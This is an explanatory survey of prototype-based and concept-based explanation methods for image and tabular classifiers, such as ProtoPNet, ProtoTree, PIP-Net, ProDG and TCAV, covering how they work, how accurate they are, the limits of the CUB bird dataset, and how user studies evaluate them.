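# Concept-based and prototype explanations for image and tabular models, and how they fare with users

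## Explaining a model with examples and with concepts

Example-based and concept-based explanations are two families of methods in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. An example-based explanation points to typical cases, or parts of cases, that a new input resembles. A concept-based explanation names properties a person would recognise, such as a striped chest or a hooked beak, and relates them to the output. Most of these methods are for neural networks that classify images. A smaller body of work covers tabular data, which lenders and hospitals use in many of their models. Both families grew out of dissatisfaction with the older and still dominant practice of scoring each raw input, such as a pixel or a table column, by how much it contributed to the output.

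### Three explanations of one prediction

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the photograph that counted most. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of heatmap in *This Looks Like That* and observed that the coarsest usually highlights the whole bird, while finer kinds pick out a head or a wing. Either way, the viewer learns that the label seems to rest on the bird and not on the branch behind it. But the heatmap doesn't show what about the head mattered. It could be the red, the length of the bill or the pattern of the feathers. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make this the main complaint against heatmaps. They also cite tests in which some heatmaps stayed the same after experimenters had randomised the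 network's parameters, so the regions a heatmap marks need checking too.

Chen and colleagues offered a prototype instead. Their classifier, ProtoPNet, compares patches of the new photograph with patches from training photographs and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarity scores. The woodpecker's head matched the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training set with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched another training patch with a score of 4.392. This gives the viewer a familiar kind of reason, that one patch looks like another. But two woodpecker heads share a colour, an outline, and perhaps a pose and a blurred green background, and the viewer can't tell from the pictures which of these raised the score. The score is also hard to interpret without others to compare it with. For example, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head of its own species and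 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

A list of concepts for the woodpecker might read "red crown, striped wing, long bill", with a number beside each. Some models also combine the concepts into a rule. Poeta and colleagues reproduce one that classifies a medium-sized bird with a hooked bill and no white on its throat as a black-footed albatross. Words let a person check the explanation against the photograph and dispute it. However, the list usually doesn't show where each concept appears in the image, and it can only contain concepts that a person or algorithm put into the vocabulary. A label may also fail to describe what the model detects. People attach "curved beak" to a number inside the model, but Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the number may reflect cues to the species as a whole and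 have little to do with the beak.

### Prototypes, exemplars, parts and concepts

A prototype is a typical case, or part of one, to which a model or an explanation compares a new input. A prototype that is a whole instance from the data, such as a photograph or a table row, is called an exemplar, and one that covers only part of an instance is called a prototypical part. A prototypical part can be a patch of an image or a few columns of a table with ranges of values. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), a position paper in favour of prototypes for tabular data, gives the example of an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with debts above $5,000. A concept is a human-understandable property that serves as a unit of explanation, such as "striped chest" or "financial instability", the paper's name for that combination of income and debt.

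Papers differ on whether a prototype counts as a concept. Poeta and colleagues reviewed work published from 2017 to July 2023, in what they describe as the first systematic review of the area, and they count prototypes as one of four types of concept. The other three are attributes that people define in advance, clusters that an algorithm finds without labels, and phrases taken from textual descriptions of the classes. This grouping is somewhat reasonable, because all four are higher-level than pixels, but it obscures a difference that matters to users. Users have to work out for themselves what a prototype means, because it has no name like those given to predefined concepts.

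### What goes on between the pixels and the label

Nearly all of these methods work on a neural network's internal activations. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit weights and combines the numbers from the layer before and passes on a single number, its activation. The network takes in pixel values and outputs scores for the possible labels. The internal activations are all the values computed in between.

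ProtoPNet, for example, takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last image-processing layer outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell, depending on the version. With 128, the photograph becomes 49 lists of 128 numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Prototype methods compare distances in this space, so the network treats a patch of the new photograph as similar to a training patch if their points lie close together. Many concept methods instead look for a direction in the space that separates, say, striped things from things without stripes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides concept methods by where they look for a concept, which may correspond to a single neuron or only to a pattern across a whole layer.

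Closeness in the space measures similarity as the network computes it, and training does not ensure that this matches what people find similar. Each of the 49 cells has a position in the photograph, but its numbers can depend on far more than the pixels at that position. Saralajew and colleagues note that in the networks researchers commonly use, the region that can affect one activation covers most or all of the image. A box around a woodpecker's head may therefore mark a match that depends partly on the wings.

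### Post-hoc or by design, local or global

An explanation is post-hoc if it is produced for a model that was trained without it. A model is interpretable by design if it computes its prediction from the prototypes or concepts that it shows. Poeta and colleagues begin their guidelines by asking whether the user can modify the model, and the answer often decides which approach is practical. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier cannot modify it, so it has to use post-hoc methods. These do not reduce the model's accuracy, but they cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts they describe it with. ProtoPNet is interpretable by design, and so are concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then predict the label from those alone. Interpretable-by-design models do provide that kind of guarantee, but they require training a new model and are sometimes less accurate.

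Models described as transparent "by design" are only partly transparent. In ProtoPNet, the last step, from similarity scores to species, can be inspected, but the many layers that turn pixels into activations are as opaque as in any other network. Poeta and colleagues are careful to call such models transparent "at least to some extent".

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the whole model. The two matches for the woodpecker's head and wing are local. The full catalogue of 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species in Chen and colleagues' experiments, is closer to a global explanation, but few people would read all of it. A doctor with one patient mostly needs a local explanation, while an auditor mostly needs a global one. Inferring one from the other is risky. For example, if stripes push nine in ten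 zebra photographs towards the label "zebra", that does not explain the prediction for the tenth.

### Why such explanations might suit people

The psychological case for prototype explanations rests largely on the work of Eleanor Rosch, who from the 1970s on studied how people sort things into categories. Rosch argued that people judge membership by likeness to a typical member, which is why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. The older view was that membership depends on meeting a definition. Building on Rosch's work, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that classifiers draw boundaries through a space of features, while people compare a new thing with a mental centre of the category, so when an explanation shows a typical case, users don't have to translate boundaries into comparisons themselves.

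A second argument for explaining with examples is that some professionals already reason by comparing new cases with past or typical ones. Chen and colleagues cite radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical images of tumours. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite "illness scripts", the mental pictures of typical disease presentations that much clinical reasoning draws on. Lawyers in common-law countries argue from precedent by comparing the facts of their case with those of decided cases. Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning.

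This carries over to explanations of a model less than it first appears. A radiologist who compares two scans chooses the comparison case and knows why it is apt. ProtoPNet selects the comparison image by distance in its own activations, and the user has to guess why it was selected. A court that follows a precedent also states which facts made the cases alike, but a bare prototype comes with no such statement. A prototype in a trained model is also not always typical in Rosch's sense. Chen and colleagues' training procedure penalises a prototype that resembles patches of other species, which favours features that distinguish a species over features that are merely common in it.

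The claim that these explanations suit people is therefore a hypothesis about users that experiments can test. Karolczak and Stefanowski, for instance, expect that a mismatch between the model's prototype and the user's own mental picture will make the user look more closely. They concede that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied settings. They also describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's feature weights laid out clearly were worse at detecting its errors than people who were shown a black-box model.

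Developers have often left the hypothesis untested. The tables in Poeta and colleagues' survey mark 14 of 40 methods as having a user study. These are 8 of the 16 post-hoc methods and 6 of the 24 models that are interpretable by design. Neither the original ProtoPNet nor the original concept bottleneck model is among them.

### The bird photographs

Most of the examples so far have been birds because one dataset dominates this literature. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset usually called CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated the photographs. Each one has a species label, the positions of 15 body parts, and yes-or-no labels for 312 visual attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups,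 such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Poeta and colleagues list 17 works that use CUB and no more than four for any other dataset.

Bird datasets suit this research because all the species share one set of parts, which a method that reasons from parts can use. The attributes also provide ready-made concepts, along with labels to test them against. The task is hard, since some pairs of sparrows look almost the same even to expert birdwatchers. Few participants in a user study will already know the species, which makes it easier to attribute a correct answer to the explanation.

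The attribute labels are noisy, despite their number. A single worker without birding expertise labelled each photograph, and one worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) dealt with the noise by majority vote. If more than half the photographs of a species are labelled as having black wings, every photograph of that species gets the label. A bird photographed from behind is therefore labelled with its species' usual belly colour, even though its belly isn't visible. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 of the 312. Later work on concept models mostly adopted this version of the labels.

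Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. When they trained classifiers on only the labels for individual photographs, the best identified the species with 37.5 per cent accuracy, whereas published accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70 per cent. They do not treat 37.5 per cent as a strict ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label cannot record finer degrees of evidence in an image. Still, the gap is large enough that high accuracy on CUB is poor evidence that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which developers commonly pretrain their networks, including ProtoPNet.

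### Kinds of evidence, from the computer to the clinic

Computational tests are the furthest from real use because they involve no participants. Many measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model computes its output. For example, a researcher might cover the image patch that an explanation marks as decisive and check whether the label changes. These tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them on thousands of images. They can reveal that an explanation would mislead even people who understand it perfectly, but they don't show whether people can understand it.

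Reading tasks test whether people find a shared meaning in an explanation. In the intruder test, which several of the studies in Poeta and colleagues' survey used, participants see a set of images that supposedly share a concept, plus one that does not belong, and try to pick out the odd one. Other studies ask people to name what they see and then compare the names. Success shows that people agree on what the explanation means, but the model may not have used that concept. For example, a cluster of patches that everybody calls "stripes" may have had no influence on the label.

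Prediction tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing its explanations. In a variant, the distinction task, people see explanations for several candidate predictions and have to pick the correct prediction from the explanations alone. Both tasks can expose explanations that look sensible but convey nothing. However, they need careful design. If the model is usually right, a participant who recognises the object will predict the output well without any explanation, so most of the information comes from cases where the model errs. People also seldom need to predict a model's output as part of their job.

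In decision experiments, participants make the final decision with access to the model's output, and researchers compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. They mainly measure the accuracy of the decisions and reliance, which is how much the model's output changes those decisions. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is better than the person and not when it is worse. Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude, which studies usually measure by questionnaire. A participant can come to trust a model more while making worse decisions. Researchers can recruit hundreds of lay participants and assign them to conditions at random, which makes the comparisons solid. But these experiments are artificial, because someone labeling birds for a small payment has little at stake and no expertise to set against the model's output.

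An expert such as a dermatologist brings years of cases, a professional vocabulary and settled habits, and may quickly dismiss a prototype that would have persuaded a student. Experiments in which experts judge the kinds of cases they see at work come closest to real use, and a finding that explanations mislead them would carry more weight than the same finding from non-expert volunteers. But experts are scarce and expensive, so samples are often small. A study with a dozen radiologists that finds no difference cannot rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. It also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's advice unless it includes a condition that shows the model's output without an explanation.

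## Image classifiers that reason with prototype patches

ProtoPNet is the basis for a family of image classifiers that use prototypical parts. A survey of the family, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives three reasons to consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of typical images. The architecture guarantees only the first two. Most later designs are meant to make the prototypes more meaningful to people or to shorten ProtoPNet's very long explanations.

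### From distances to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, the standard kind of image network, which slides small filters across the picture. A prototype is a list of numbers, as long as the list for each of the 49 patches in the network's output, so the network can compare it with any patch directly. It subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives the squared distance d². It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

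similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a patch at d² = 4 scores about 0.22, a patch at d² = 0.1 scores about 2.40, and a perfect match scores 9.21. The curve is very steep near zero, so more than half of the scale covers matches that are all extremely close. If the bird experiments used this value of ε, the woodpecker head's score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014 from the prototype, the sparrow's 3.954 to about 0.019, and its 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow to about 0.31.

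Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per patch, and the network uses only the highest to classify the photograph. A head therefore counts the same wherever it appears. All 49 scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, are used to make the heatmap and the box that the user sees.

For each species, the last layer multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the products. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 from a prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. Suppose there are only two species, with one prototype each, and a photograph scores 2.40 on species A's prototype and 0.22 on species B's. With the starting weights, species A gets 2.40 − 0.11 = 2.29 and species B gets 0.22 − 1.20 = −0.98. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these totals into probabilities that sum to one, and A's is about 96 per cent.

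With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, ProtoPNet's last layer has 400,000 weights. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained the model and found that 99.3 per cent of these weights were practically zero, which leaves about 14 per species. A person could read 14 comparisons, but for an average CUB photograph, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes scored above a tenth of the highest score. Explaining why one species beat the other 199 would therefore involve a large share of the prototypes, while a typical figure shows only two or three matches.

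### Training, and the replacement step

Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its filters and its prototypes together while the last layer keeps the starting weights of 1 and −0.5. It minimises a sum of three terms:

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The classification loss is high when the network gives the correct species a low probability. The cluster cost is the average, over training photographs, of the smallest d² between any patch of the photograph and any prototype of its species. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of every sparrow photograph towards a sparrow prototype. The separation cost is the same average computed with prototypes of other species, with a minus sign, so lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes. A photograph whose smallest d² is 0.1 for its own species and 4 for other species contributes 0.1 to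 the cluster cost and −4 to the separation cost. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two costs.

With the last-layer weights held at 1 and −0.5, a woodpecker prototype that also fires on sparrows lowers accuracy, so training has to change the filters and prototypes. If the weights were free to change, training could adjust them to compensate for the overlap instead.

The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch, measured in the network's activations, from any training photograph of the same species. Before this, a prototype is a point that training has placed wherever it lowers the loss, and it may not match a patch in any photograph. Displaying the nearest training patch would then only approximate what the network compares new images with. An earlier prototype network used a second network to draw its prototypes, but Chen and colleagues report that it failed to produce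 realistic pictures when trained on natural images. After the replacement, each prototype has exactly the same activations as one patch in one training photograph. Without this step, the explanation "this looks like that" would not refer to a specific patch, and the claim that the model is interpretable by design would be much weaker.

Moving the prototypes also changes the scores. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement does not change a correct prediction if no prototype moves far and the top two class scores are at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart. Here m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, the required gap is always more than 13.8, so the guarantee only covers predictions with a wide margin.

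The third stage refits only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights from other species' prototypes towards zero. In the two-species example, this removes the subtractions and leaves scores of 2.40 and 0.22. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it is not a woodpecker", which is hard to show with a picture. The refit also raises accuracy without changing the prototypes.

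Replacing each prototype with the numbers from a real training patch doesn't guarantee that the picture shown for it is accurate. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the map of 49 scores and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5 per cent of values. This assumes that a cell's activation depends on the pixels at the same position, which is only loosely true. The rectangle can also enclose too much. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a case in which the heatmap marked patches of background but the rectangle around them included the subject of the photograph, so a viewer would think the model had used the subject.

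Some prototypes represent background. Chen and colleagues remove these automatically by looking for prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. When Schlinge and colleagues applied this pruning, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent. They take the drop as a sign that such prototypes still contribute to the classification, but it is smaller than the variation between their training runs. Their other measurements are more informative, because the pruned and unpruned models overlapped with the background to a similar degree.

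### Flexible and shared prototypes

Two early variants changed the prototypes and kept the weighted sum. One of them, Deformable ProtoPNet, makes the prototypes less rigid. Davoodi and colleagues explain that the features within a prototype can take different positions in different images while the prototype still represents the same thing. A prototype that covers an eye and a bill could then match a bird that has turned its head. This makes matching more flexible, but a viewer has to follow several parts whose positions vary, instead of the single box that ProtoPNet shows.

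ProtoPool lets species share prototypes from a common pool. Each species has a number of slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the pool. Training sharpens each distribution until it settles on a single prototype. ProtoPool scores a prototype by its highest similarity in the image minus its average similarity, which favours a prototype that matches in one place over one that matches everywhere, as blurred foliage might. Schlinge and colleagues tested it on CUB with 205 prototypes, and it reached 67.3 per cent accuracy. They concluded that it had difficulty finding meaningful shared parts for the birds, though sharing worked better on datasets with coarser categories.

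### ProtoTree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replace the weighted sum with ProtoTree, a binary decision tree with one prototype at each node. A photograph goes right at a node if it contains a patch close to that node's prototype, and left otherwise. In their example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager. The missing stripe counts as evidence, whereas ProtoPNet's training is designed to discourage using missing features this way.

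During training the tree is soft, so every photograph goes both ways in different proportions. The share that goes right is exp(−d), where d is the unsquared distance to the nearest patch. The patch with d² = 0.1 from the earlier example would send 73 per cent to the right, and the patch with d² = 4 only 14 per cent. The share that reaches a leaf is the product of the shares along the way. Each leaf holds its own probabilities for the 200 species, and the prediction is their average, weighted by these shares. Training needs no cluster or separation cost because the classification loss alone shapes the prototypes.

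A tree of height h has 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 decision nodes. For CUB, Nauta and colleagues used a height of nine, which gives 512 leaves and 511 decision nodes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. Many leaves have nearly equal probabilities for all species, so they contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Removing them left about 202 prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 82.2 per cent. The tree can then be made hard, so that each photograph follows only its most probable path. The hard tree gave the same answer as the soft one on 99.9 per cent of test photographs, using 8.3 decisions on average and at most nine.

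A person can examine all nine pictures, and the tree makes some flaws in the model's reasoning easy to find. One node separated grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. But individual steps can still be hard to interpret. Nauta and colleagues found prototypes near the root less meaningful than those near the leaves, since a single patch near the root has to split a large and varied set of species in two. They also noted that it isn't always clear why the model considers two patches alike.

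### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) starts from that last problem and illustrates it with clip-art of two children who are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree learn from class labels, which don't require them to represent suns and dogs separately. A single prototype for both would classify every picture correctly, but its explanations would match a dog with a sun.

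PIP-Net uses each channel of the network's output as a prototype, instead of having separate prototype vectors. A channel is one position in the list of numbers for each patch. A softmax makes each patch's numbers sum to one, so they act as probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. A prototype's presence score for the photograph is its highest value over all patches, between 0 and 1. The last layer multiplies presence scores by weights that can't be negative, so a prototype can't lower a species' score. If two prototypes with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 carry weights of 2 and 3 for a species, they add 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 points.

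The prototypes form before training uses any class labels. The training procedure makes two altered versions of each photograph that a person would still find alike, and compares the prototype probabilities for the same patch in both. To calculate the alignment loss, it multiplies the two probabilities for each prototype, sums the products, and takes the negative logarithm. If both versions assign the patch wholly to the same prototype, the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the sum is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the versions agree. The loss therefore favours decisive assignments as well as consistent ones. Assigning every patch to a single prototype would also reduce the loss to zero, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training photographs. The classification loss is added only after this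 stage, together with an adjustment to the class scores that drives most weights to zero.

This works better for the sun and the dog than for birds. The network will represent two versions of one wing similarly, but the alignment loss does not require the wings of two different birds to share a prototype, or prevent a wing and a similarly textured tail from sharing one. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypical parts in its explanations that lack conceptual clarity.

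PIP-Net's explanations are much shorter than ProtoPNet's. In Schlinge and colleagues' retraining, it kept 858 of 2,048 possible prototypes for CUB, and about 68 responded noticeably to an average photograph, compared with 1,348 for ProtoPNet. It was also the most accurate of the models they compared, at 74.0 per cent. PIP-Net can also abstain. None of its weights are negative, so a photograph with no relevant prototypes scores near zero for every class, which the user can read as "unknown". But the softmax still distributes every patch among the prototypes, so abstaining works only if unfamiliar patches go to prototypes with no weight or are spread thinly over many.

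### Prototypes on frozen foundation models

All the models described so far retrain their image network for the task. Since about 2025, researchers have increasingly left the network unchanged and trained only the prototypes. They use vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast image collections to serve many purposes, and DINOv2 is a common choice. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype model built this way, ProtoFM, which has only about a million trainable parameters.

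ProtoFM passes a foundation model's activations for each patch through a small trainable layer and measures the angle between the result and each prototype. It then averages each prototype's few best matches in the image and scores each class by a weighted sum of these averages, with no negative weights. As in PIP-Net, the model is trained to give two versions of a patch the same prototype. Patches that the foundation model encodes alike must also receive similar prototypes, and a further loss term keeps different prototypes apart. Turbé and colleagues chose foundation models partly because they work well for outlining objects, which suggests that a patch's activations describe what is at that position. That would help with misplaced boxes.

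There is some evidence that retraining damages the parts. *DisParQ* (2026), which proposes another method of this kind, compares frozen and retrained versions of PIP-Net and of a recent method called *ProtoQuant* (2026). Retraining made ProtoQuant more accurate, but its purity on CUB, a measure of how consistently a prototype falls on one body part, dropped from 44.0 to 16.3. Its parts also became nearly useless for locating the bird's features, with the error rising from 11.59 to 14.47, close to the 15.50 obtained by guessing the average position. PIP-Net lost both accuracy and purity, though it became slightly better at locating features on CUB. Training a network to name the species apparently makes its parts less consistent if something else predicts the label better, which fits what Nauta and colleagues suspected about class labels.

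### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks on cropped CUB photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 points better to 3.5 points worse, depending on the underlying network. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 per cent accuracy but required three times as many prototypes. ProtoTree reached 82.2 per cent, compared with ProtoPNet's 79.2, but the tree may account for little of the gain. Nauta and colleagues started from a larger network pretrained on plant and animal photographs, while ProtoPNet's was pretrained on the general-purpose ImageNet.

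Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *ProDG*, comparing several prototype methods with ordinary networks. The prototype methods include ST-ProtoPNet, a more accurate descendant of ProtoPNet, and InfoDisent, which is designed for large datasets.

| Prototype model | Network underneath | Accuracy on CUB | Ordinary network | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | Chen and colleagues |
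| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| ST-ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 78.2% | 76.0% | Borycki and colleagues |
| ST-ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 88.0% | 78.7% | Borycki and colleagues |
| InfoDisent | ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 78.7% | Borycki and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the models. The ordinary ResNet-34 scores 82.3 per cent in one comparison and 76.0 in the other, so preparation matters at least as much as prototypes do. Changing the network raises ST-ProtoPNet's score by almost ten points but the ordinary classifier's by fewer than three, so something else probably changed too, such as the images used for pretraining. Schlinge and colleagues' lower figures come from a shared set-up that they expected to reduce accuracy.

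Foundation models have since raised the accuracy expected of image classifiers. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), a single linear layer on top of a frozen DINOv2 reaches 87.9 per cent accuracy on CUB, about eight points above the best single ProtoPNet. A prototype model can come close, since retrained ProtoQuant reaches 87.0 per cent on cropped photographs, but the retraining degraded its prototype parts.

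There is good evidence that prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly in fine-grained recognition, such as identifying birds, but on broader tasks the loss depends on the network. On ImageNet, Borycki and colleagues list InfoDisent at 67.8 per cent with a ResNet-50, which reaches 80.8 per cent on its own. With the stronger ConvNeXt-L, the gap is only 1.3 points.

### ProDG: prototypes without the training data

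Unlike the other methods here, ProDG is post-hoc. It explains an existing classifier, which avoids the accuracy question. A predecessor, EPIC, also does this, but it cuts its prototypes from a collection of images, which a hospital may be unable to share. ProDG instead generates its prototypes with FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model.

A single visual feature usually spreads over many channels of a network, so ProDG first rotates the space of activations to concentrate each feature in one channel. It measures this concentration by purity, defined as the channel's strongest activation divided by the length of the full activation vector at that position. In a network with two channels, a patch with activations (3, 4) gives the second channel a purity of 4/5. A rotation can turn the patch into (5, 0), which gives the first channel a purity of 1. If the classifier's weights were (1, 2), the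 class score was 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating the weights in the same way gives (2.2, 0.4), and the score is still 11. The rotation therefore can't change the classifier's accuracy, which also stayed the same in the experiments.

For each channel, ProDG then looks for a text prompt whose pictures activate that channel and little else. It begins with the class name that does this best and adjusts the numbers that encode the prompt. One penalty keeps the prompt close to its starting point, and another prevents all the pictures from looking the same. The search alternates between improving the prompts and improving the rotation. To explain a prediction, ProDG selects the channels that added most to the class score and shows generated pictures for each, with a box around the active region.

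Borycki and colleagues claim that the rotation guarantees absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions. This is true of the class scores, but the pictures may not show what the channel responds to in real photographs, because they can only show what FLUX can generate. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that specialised fields would need their own generators. The hospital would need one trained on medical images, which brings back part of the problem that ProDG was meant to solve.

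Borycki and colleagues ran their user study as an anonymous, unpaid online questionnaire with three images from ImageNet and three from CUB. In one task, participants saw two explanations, one that started from the classes the model had activated most strongly and one that started from random classes, and chose the one that fitted the image. On ImageNet they were right 73 per cent of the time with ProDG, 59 per cent with InfoDisent and 57 per cent with EPIC. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was lower on CUB, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the species.

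Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. ProDG's lead is small, and participants couldn't know how the model had decided, so they could judge only how convincing the pictures looked. The 73 per cent is more informative, but the comparison behind it may be unreliable. The standard deviations for ProDG and EPIC, 0.44 and 0.50, are consistent with scoring each answer as right or wrong, but InfoDisent's 0.15 is far too small for that, so the three figures don't seem to have been calculated in the same way. Borycki and colleagues also don't state how many people took part.

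## Finding concepts inside a trained image model

Like ProDG, post-hoc concept methods explain a trained classifier, but in terms of properties such as "striped". In some methods, an analyst chooses a concept and tests whether the model responds to it. In others, an algorithm searches the model's activations for recurring patterns, and people then name them.

### Testing for a concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's label "zebra". She collects a probe dataset made up of photographs of striped things, which needn't include zebras, and random photographs. The dataset can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

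She runs the photographs through the network and records their activations at one layer, so each photograph becomes a point in a space. She then fits a linear classifier, which separates the striped photographs from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length one that is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next step measures how the zebra score changes when the activations of a zebra photograph move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative:

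S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the photograph's activations, h is the rest of the network up to the class score, and v is the CAV. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the score rises with each activation. In a layer with two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The result is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. For another photograph with a gradient of (1, −1), the result is −0.2, so the same step would lower the score.

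The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 82 out of 100, the score is 0.82. Only the sign of each derivative counts, so a photograph with a small positive S(x) adds as much to the score as one with a large positive S(x). A score of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 82 per cent of the prediction.

The score also means little until the analyst compares it with a baseline. If she replaces the striped photographs with a second set of random ones, the linear classifier still produces a direction with its own TCAV score, which can be far from 0.5. In the extreme case where the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so almost any direction scores either 0 or 1. A score of 0.82 for stripes is fairly good evidence that they matter for zebras if CAVs from random photographs stay between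 0.45 and 0.55, but it is no evidence if they score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9.

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of a widely used network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and they correctly discarded it after the test. But with 500 repetitions, even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant, so a significant effect is consistent but not necessarily large.

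TCAV found that image models associated some classes with expected concepts, such as fire engines with "red", and others with worrying ones, such as aprons with "female". Kim and colleagues also applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

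A controlled test of TCAV used networks trained on photographs with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched this result. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps identified the more important cue only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. No participants saw TCAV scores, so the test doesn't show that people would have understood them better.

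### Three ways a CAV can mislead

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined what a CAV represents besides the concept it is named after. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, a dataset of generated images of coloured and textured shapes. The researchers control which properties occur together and which determine the class, so they know what an accurate model has to use.

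Nicolson and colleagues first tested whether CAVs for the same concept agree across layers. If two CAVs from different layers mean the same thing, adding one to the earlier layer's activations should have the same effect as adding the other to the later layer's. They proved that this can hold for every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats exactly along the CAV, which is unlikely in a real network. They also adjusted the later vector directly to reduce the mismatch but could not eliminate it. CAVs for the same concept did, however, match better than random vectors.

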